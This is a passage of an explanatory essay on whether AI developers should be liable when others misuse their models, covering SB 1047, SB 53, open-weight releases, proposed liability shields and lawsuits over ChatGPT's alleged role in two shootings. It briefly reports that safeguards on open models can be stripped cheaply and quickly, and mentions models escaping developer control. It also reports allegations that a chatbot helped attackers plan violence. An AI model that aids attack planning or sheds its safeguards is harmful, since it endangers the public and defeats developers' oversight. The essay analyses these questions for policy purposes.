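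Weil compared AI development with blasting, crop dusting and hazardous waste disposal rather than with guns. American courts may impose strict liability for an activity if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant, foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil wrote in May 2024 that no one had yet trained a model with 10^26 operations, so doing so was certainly uncommon. But a blasting company injures people with its own explosion, whereas misuse involves someone else committing a crime with a product the maker has already released. The doctrine therefore fits a model that escapes its developer's control better than one that a terrorist downloads.

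He answered the worry about innovation by arguing that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a model that does more good than harm should still be profitable. This assumes that the developer receives most of the benefit, which conflicts with Ramakrishnan's point about benefits to outsiders.

In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with holdings in nearly 100 AI companies, made the slogan's argument that blame belongs to the wrongdoer. The firm noted that federal law already punishes people who make biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks, and objected to targeting AI technology "rather than penalizing bad conduct". It used a comparison with computers rather than guns, likening the bill's thresholds to 1990s export controls on supercomputers that would now cover a smartphone. *Stop Losing on AI Liability*, published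 by From the New World, quoted Ng's motor comparison and urged Congress to separate the liability of users from that of researchers, using the legal protection of websites as its model. PLCAA would have been a closer precedent because it deals with physical injury.

Supporters replied that California already holds people responsible for injuries they cause by a lack of ordinary care, so the criminal's guilt doesn't settle whether the developer was also careless. In a statement for the US Senate, Mackenzie Arnold also argued that liability does little to deter people who know they are breaking the law, while developers have the most control over whether powerful systems reach them.

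Arnold also warned that courts may treat a criminal's act, or a criminal's alteration of the model, as breaking the chain of causation, in which case ordinary law might not hold a careless developer liable. The bill's supporters often said that it mostly clarified duties developers already had, while Andreessen Horowitz insisted that it created new liability. If Arnold is right, the firm may well have been right too, but such a gap in existing law is also a reason to want the bill. The firm itself gave a weaker argument, that contracts between developers and users often rule out negligence claims for purely financial loss, which doesn't cover a bystander who is hurt in a cyberattack and has signed no contract.

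### Models that anyone can download

The critics had a better case on open-weight models. Once a developer has published the weights, it can no longer watch for misuse or close a user's account. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that people who already have the files can still pass them on after a website takes them down. The French company Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

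A gun manufacturer is in a similar position, since it can't supervise a pistol after the sale or make the owner return it. But anyone who has an open model can change it and, unlike someone with a stolen pistol, make as many copies as they like. According to Brookings, a determined person in 2024 could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

If somebody else removed an open-weight model's safeguards, the developer can fairly say that the model that caused the harm was no longer the one it released. But the developer knew how easily the safeguards could be removed, and every later copy came from its single decision to release the weights, which it couldn't reverse.

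Opponents focused on developers' liability for models that other people had altered. The trade group Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes a critic who said that open developers would "assume indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training". The libertarian magazine Reason predicted that these developers would keep their models closed to avoid the risk. Some critics also feared the shutdown requirement, which developers could not have met for copies on other people's computers. The final text removed that problem by limiting the requirement to models the developer controls.

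The duty of reasonable care remained, and Ng's point matters here. If no safeguard survives fine-tuning, the only adequate precaution with a truly dangerous model may be to keep the weights private. NTIA mentions the alternative of weakening a model's dangerous knowledge before release, but says that researchers don't yet know how well such methods work. So the bill could have stopped some open releases, but only of very expensive models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Weil openly accepted that result, arguing that a developer should restrict access to a model if it can't be confident that the model is incapable of enormous damage in the wrong hands.

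*What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), published by the AI company Answer.AI, proposed regulating the deployment of models in products or services, but not their release. It argued that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly sell access to their models, so rules about release would burden their open competitors and spare the three companies. This is a fair point about competition, but the proposal has an obvious gap in preventing misuse, because a criminal who uses a downloaded model for a cyberattack is the one deploying it and will ignore the rules.

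Users also face technical limits in taking over responsibility for an open model. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, compare open-weight models with open-source software, which outsiders can inspect, repair and rebuild. Companies such as Meta publish the weights but keep the training data private, so outsiders can adjust a model but can't rebuild it. A business that finds a deep flaw may have to go back to the original developer, much as it would with a closed model.

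### What an open model adds

Defenders of open release often argued from marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what is already available. In NTIA's version, a risk counts only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from models whose weights are already public. NTIA included the last condition because nobody can withdraw those models.

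NTIA applied that test and concluded in July 2024 that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. It found that no existing model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than they could get from the internet.

This conclusion supported leaving open models alone in 2024, but it quickly became less convincing. Ramakrishnan cites an Anthropic model that by April 2026 had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. That model was closed, but NTIA expected open models to match closed ones within months or years. It also saw a flaw in waiting for proof, since evidence of a model's danger might arrive only after its release.

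SB 1047 also contained a marginal-risk test, but a stricter one. A developer could excuse itself by showing that the dangerous information was publicly available from sources other than a model covered by the bill, so it couldn't point to a rival's equally dangerous model. Without that restriction, each developer could have used the others' releases to excuse its own. NTIA also rejected the idea that the existence of equally unsafe models makes it wise to distribute another.

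Open Source Defense, a gun-rights group, argues in *OSD 384*, a 2026 newsletter, that the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms, is a better guide to AI than the First, which protects speech. It reads the Second Amendment as meaning that dangerous technology should be decentralised, and that the good effects of spreading it will counteract the bad ones. It wants people to have rights to create, sell, buy and possess AI for the same reasons.

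The newsletter's argument differs from "guns don't kill people" because it accepts that AI is dangerous and gives that as the reason governments shouldn't control it. The claim about good effects has some merit, because attackers and defenders can use the same model to find a weakness, and NTIA counted cyber defence among the benefits of open weights. It is harder to see how wide access to a model protects anyone from a biological weapon. The argument is also about whether the state may restrict a technology, and doesn't settle who should compensate the injured. A gun manufacturer can be liable for selling a gun carelessly even if the buyer has a right to own it.

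### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not anyone was using the model in a risky setting or for critical decisions.

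Newsom agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he called for safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors". He did not say that only users should answer for misuse. He faulted the bill for leaving out small models, whereas opponents had complained that it would catch small developers. His preference for looking at how people use a model resembles Ng's, but he made no comparison with motors or guns.

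Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. It kept the idea of a written safety plan but made it a disclosure requirement. Large developers must publish their plans, report serious safety incidents, and not mislead the public about how they manage catastrophic risks. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down, while the new bill required them only to disclose whether they could. Later amendments, which the committee also summarised, reserved the full requirements for developers with at least $500 million in revenue and lowered the maximum fine, which had been $10 million.

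SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's provisions on liability for harm. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that Wiener ended one message announcing the changes with "No liability," meaning that the bill created none. Unlike PLCAA, SB 53 doesn't block claims under other law, so a victim of misuse in California can still sue a developer for negligence, and can now compare the developer's conduct with its published safety plan.

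## Testing the comparison: lawsuits over ChatGPT and proposed shields for AI developers

AI developers have no federal protection like PLCAA, so victims of misuse can sue them under ordinary law. Victims of two mass shootings are suing OpenAI. Both attackers had used its chatbot, ChatGPT, and the victims say the company shares the blame. No court has yet decided whether it does.

### Florida State University

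A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The widow of one victim says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Reese Gourley, a student he shot, filed her own federal suit in August 2026 against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies. She wants compensation for her injuries and punitive damages, according to Sutton (2026), *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

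OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss one of the suits. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. The first argument depends on what he typed and what the company could have inferred from it. The second could succeed even if his plan was obvious, since American courts don't usually require anyone to protect strangers from somebody else's crime. One exception is *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens to kill someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. But OpenAI is not a therapist, and Florida's law may differ from California's.

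The lack of a duty to warn is a defense only to the claim that OpenAI kept quiet. The plaintiffs also say that ChatGPT helped the gunman, and a company with no duty to rescue people can still be liable for carelessly helping someone endanger them. The widow has also told the court that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct. As of early December 2026, no ruling on the company's motion had been reported.

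### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed two relatives at home, six people at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI says that it had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that she opened another. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for the company not telling the police about the banned account.

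According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), the lawsuits also allege that an automated system flagged the first account for "gun violence activity and attack planning" about eight months before the shooting. They allege that an internal safety team then recommended telling the police, and that the company's leaders vetoed the idea to protect its reputation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, has said that the people making these decisions do prioritise safety. He also called it "absolutely false" that Chris Lehane, the executive whom the suits blame, was involved in the original decision. Neither account has been tested at trial.

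Victims and relatives brought seven cases in California in April 2026, and people who had been at the school brought 30 more in September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had left mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province has since sued too.

OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss the victims' cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the shooting raises questions about the province's police, schools, gun regulation and mental-health treatment. The witnesses and records are also there. This is a reasonable argument about where to hold the trial, but it doesn't address whether the company was careless. No ruling on the request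 had been reported by early December.

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered OpenAI's logs of the attacker's conversations to be released on 8 December, except for those about weapons and explosives. The order did not decide whether OpenAI was negligent. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes Corley as calling ChatGPT's responses to the attacker "a central issue in these cases". The cases are therefore about what the chatbot told the attacker as well as the decision not to call the police.

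### What hosting changes

A gun manufacturer normally knows nothing about a pistol after it leaves the factory. A developer that hosts its model receives every request on its own computers. It can refuse a request or close the account, and it generates a new answer each time. A gun sale happens once, whereas a hosted service supplies the user again with every reply, possibly after the user has given it reason to worry. This makes OpenAI less like a gun factory than like a shop with a regular customer. (An open-weight model is much closer to the gun.)

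The Tumbler Ridge allegations therefore resemble negligent entrustment, which depends on what a supplier knew about a particular person. Mexico's complaint against Smith & Wesson failed partly because it identified no rogue dealer or illegal sale. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, by contrast, identify the account, the month and the danger that the company's system allegedly detected.

Negligent entrustment is an imperfect fit. It traditionally covers physical things such as cars and guns, so a court would have to extend it to an online service. OpenAI also stopped supplying the attacker when it closed her first account. To win on this theory, the plaintiffs would probably need to show that the company knew, or should have known, that the second account was hers. The failure to call the police may have been wrong, but it was not entrustment, just as a shopkeeper who refuses to sell petrol to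 an arsonist but tells nobody has not entrusted him with anything.

Hosting a model also affects whether its answers count as the company's own words. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) distinguishes carriers, such as phone companies, which aren't liable for what their customers say, from publishers, such as newspapers, which are liable because they choose their words. In June 2026 a German court treated Google's AI search summaries as Google's own words and held the company liable for them. The ruling doesn't bind American courts, and it concerned the summaries themselves rather than a crime committed by a reader. Still, it is hard to see a chatbot as a mere carrier when it writes half of the conversation. For the same reason, Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, is an uncertain defence for a company whose model wrote the reply.

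OpenAI could reply that an attacker might have found the same information elsewhere. That is a good answer to a claim based on a fact available in any library, because the plaintiffs must show that the company's carelessness made a difference. It works less well against a claim that a chatbot encouraged someone, and not at all against the claim about the police. The plaintiffs' difficulty with that claim is showing that a police visit eight months earlier would have prevented the attack.

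Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and worst thoughts, and a developer that faces lawsuits for missing a threat has a reason to read and report more of what they say. When OpenAI tried to keep the logs sealed, it cited privacy law, including a federal statute that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications. Corley found that the company hadn't shown that the statute applies to ChatGPT, but users can still have a legitimate interest in privacy.

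Intent is also hard to judge, particularly when real attackers are so rare. Suppose a service has 500 million users, 50 of whom are planning a shooting. An automated filter catches 45 of them and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 other users, or about 5,000 people. Less than 1% of the flagged users are dangerous, so reporting them all would send the police to thousands of novelists, gamers and angry teenagers. If human reviewers then read the flagged conversations and keep 36 of the real cases and only 100 of the false alarms, more than a quarter of the remaining users are dangerous, and the case for calling the police is far stronger. I made up these numbers, but the example suggests why it matters whether OpenAI's staff reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account and what they recommended.

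### Dean Ball's argument for a shield

The policy researcher Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that lawsuits are a bad way to deal with AI misuse. He compares AI to electricity and the telephone, which people can use for almost anything. Someone cheated over the phone can't sue the phone company. Ball also imagines a world of apes in which somebody discovers a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence, and starts selling the water. He argues that if the seller were liable for everything anyone ever did with that intelligence, the industry would soon disappear.

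The example has the same weakness as Ng's example of motors, since negligence law doesn't make a seller pay for every misuse. The phone company comparison is also weaker for a hosted model, because the model writes half of the conversation, which a phone company doesn't do. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards that only the developer could take primary responsibility for.

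Ball's practical objections are better. Victims tend to sue whoever has the most money, so if a start-up builds a careless product on a large developer's model, the large developer is the likely target. Judges and juries with no expertise would write the first safety standards case by case, in the order the accidents happened. And only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal vaccine compensation programme. But that last point supports a compensation fund, which the outline of his plan doesn't include.

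Under the plan, a government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. Developers that chose to join and passed their audits would be immune from tort suits over other people's misuse of their AI. To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, which would end the immunity of every developer that body had certified.

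### The shields next to PLCAA

Illinois SB 3444, a 2026 bill that OpenAI supported, would protect developers only against claims over catastrophes, such as an incident that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion of damage. In its March 2026 framework, the White House instead asked Congress to restrict the states, recommending that they not "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models" (quoted in Kraus, 2026, *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*).

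| | Whom it protects | What they must do | Suits that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLCAA | Licensed gun makers, importers and dealers; ammunition sellers; trade associations | Nothing beyond holding any required licence | Those within the six exceptions |
| Ball's plan | Developers that opt in | Pass yearly private audits | Tort suits over reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct; claims under statutes; suits over the developer's own use of a model |
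| Illinois SB 3444 | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Publish safety and transparency reports | Suits over smaller harms, or over harm the developer caused intentionally or recklessly |
| White House framework | AI developers facing state penalties | Nothing specified | Cases under generally applicable laws, including laws on fraud and consumer protection |

Ball's plan and SB 3444 both require more of companies than PLCAA does, though publishing a report is much easier than passing an audit. Both also leave developers liable for recklessness, an exception that Congress removed from PLCAA before passing it.

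Ball would still allow claims under statutes, so the families in *Soto* wouldn't have had to spend years arguing about whether a consumer-protection law counted. Florida's consumer-protection suit against OpenAI could also continue. A federal judge sent that case back to state court, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026).

Ball's plan is harsher to victims than PLCAA on negligent entrustment. PLCAA allows such claims against gun sellers, but Ball would block them against AI developers unless the developer had been at least grossly negligent. If OpenAI had joined a scheme like his, proving ordinary carelessness would not be enough for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs to win. They would have to argue that overruling a safety team's warning was at least grossly negligent.

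SB 3444 wouldn't affect either shooting case, because neither attack came near its threshold. Ball suggests that lawmakers could instead limit immunity to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million of property damage. That seems better. Although a developer may most need protection from a claim that could bankrupt it, it also has the most reason to prevent the largest disasters.

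The law firm Jenner & Block compared the White House framework to PLCAA and Section 230. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues wrote in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it opened the door to "a significant potential liability shield". The framework does resemble PLCAA, but Levin and Lytton read PLCAA as leaving legislatures free to create new claims, whereas the framework would stop states from writing special rules on misuse of AI. States could still enforce general laws. Ordinary negligence might count as a general law, and the shooting suits would then survive. But Kraus notes that the phrase "general applicability" is ambiguous, and Cooper and colleagues call the framework a wish list rather than statutory text.

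### Would a case under a law like SB 1047 survive?

Suppose California had enacted SB 1047 and Congress had then copied PLCAA for AI, including the predicate exception. A developer spends $200 million on computing power to train a model. Its own tests show that the model gives precise instructions for attacking a power grid, and its managers release it anyway without fixing the problem. A criminal follows the instructions and does $600 million of damage. The state attorney general sues for damages and a fine of up to $20 million.

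PLCAA's bar applies to governments, so the attorney general needs an exception. The exception first requires a statute "applicable to the sale or marketing" of the product. SB 1047 expressly regulated AI models and banned releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk. That probably satisfies the courts' tests if the developer sells access to the model. If the developer gives the weights away, a court might say there was no sale. The bill's rules on training models and protecting them from theft have even less to do with sales. To make the exception work for AI, Congress would have to add "release" to it.

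The attorney general must also show that the developer knowingly broke the law. The test results and the managers' decision are good evidence of that here. But if the managers had run poor tests and honestly believed the model was safe, they might have failed to take the reasonable care that SB 1047 required without knowing it. The case would then fail. Finally, the violation must be a proximate cause of the damage. The developer would argue that the criminal was to blame, and the attorney general would answer, as the appeals court did in Mexico's case, that the exception would be useless if a crime always broke the chain of causation.

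So the state could still punish a developer that knowingly released a dangerous model, but not one that was only careless. It might also be able to seek a court order before anyone misused the model, since PLCAA only bars suits over harm from misuse. The White House framework would probably block the whole case, because SB 1047 was a law specifically for AI and the fine would penalise a developer for someone else's crime.

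### The federal debate in autumn 2026

In September 2026 several prominent Republicans called for AI companies to be liable. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, said that product liability, rather than a system of government approval, should discipline the industry (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Product liability fits malfunctions better than misuse, because a victim of misuse would usually have to show that missing safeguards made the model defective. If Congress copied PLCAA's rule that a crime is the sole proximate cause of an injury, it would remove most liability for misuse.

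On 15 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the "best way to guarantee safety" was to hold AI creators "liable for what they build and generate" (FedScoop, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, 2026). A week later, Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, quoted him as saying, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility." These remarks are hard to reconcile with a broad liability shield, but the March framework concerned what states may do, and Bessent could consistently oppose a federal exemption while wanting to limit state penalties.

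On 17 September, Senator Josh Hawley responded to AI executives who wanted an antitrust exemption by proposing to "make them liable for whatever bad stuff their bots do". Read literally, that is strict liability. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, agreed with Hawley but complained that others were using liability as an argument against regulation. Marcus is right that liability doesn't remove the need for regulation, since a developer may be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

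A bipartisan group of senators called for both civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Under their proposal, blaming the user would not clear the maker, as it would under the slogan's logic.

There are also signs of a move toward shielding developers. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website, describes a White House body urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Even if the report is accurate, the limits would apply to penalties from regulators, not lawsuits by victims.

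As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general liability shield for AI developers or a law making them liable for their users' crimes, so ordinary tort law still governed the Florida State and Tumbler Ridge suits. The California court had not yet decided whether the Canadian victims must refile in British Columbia.
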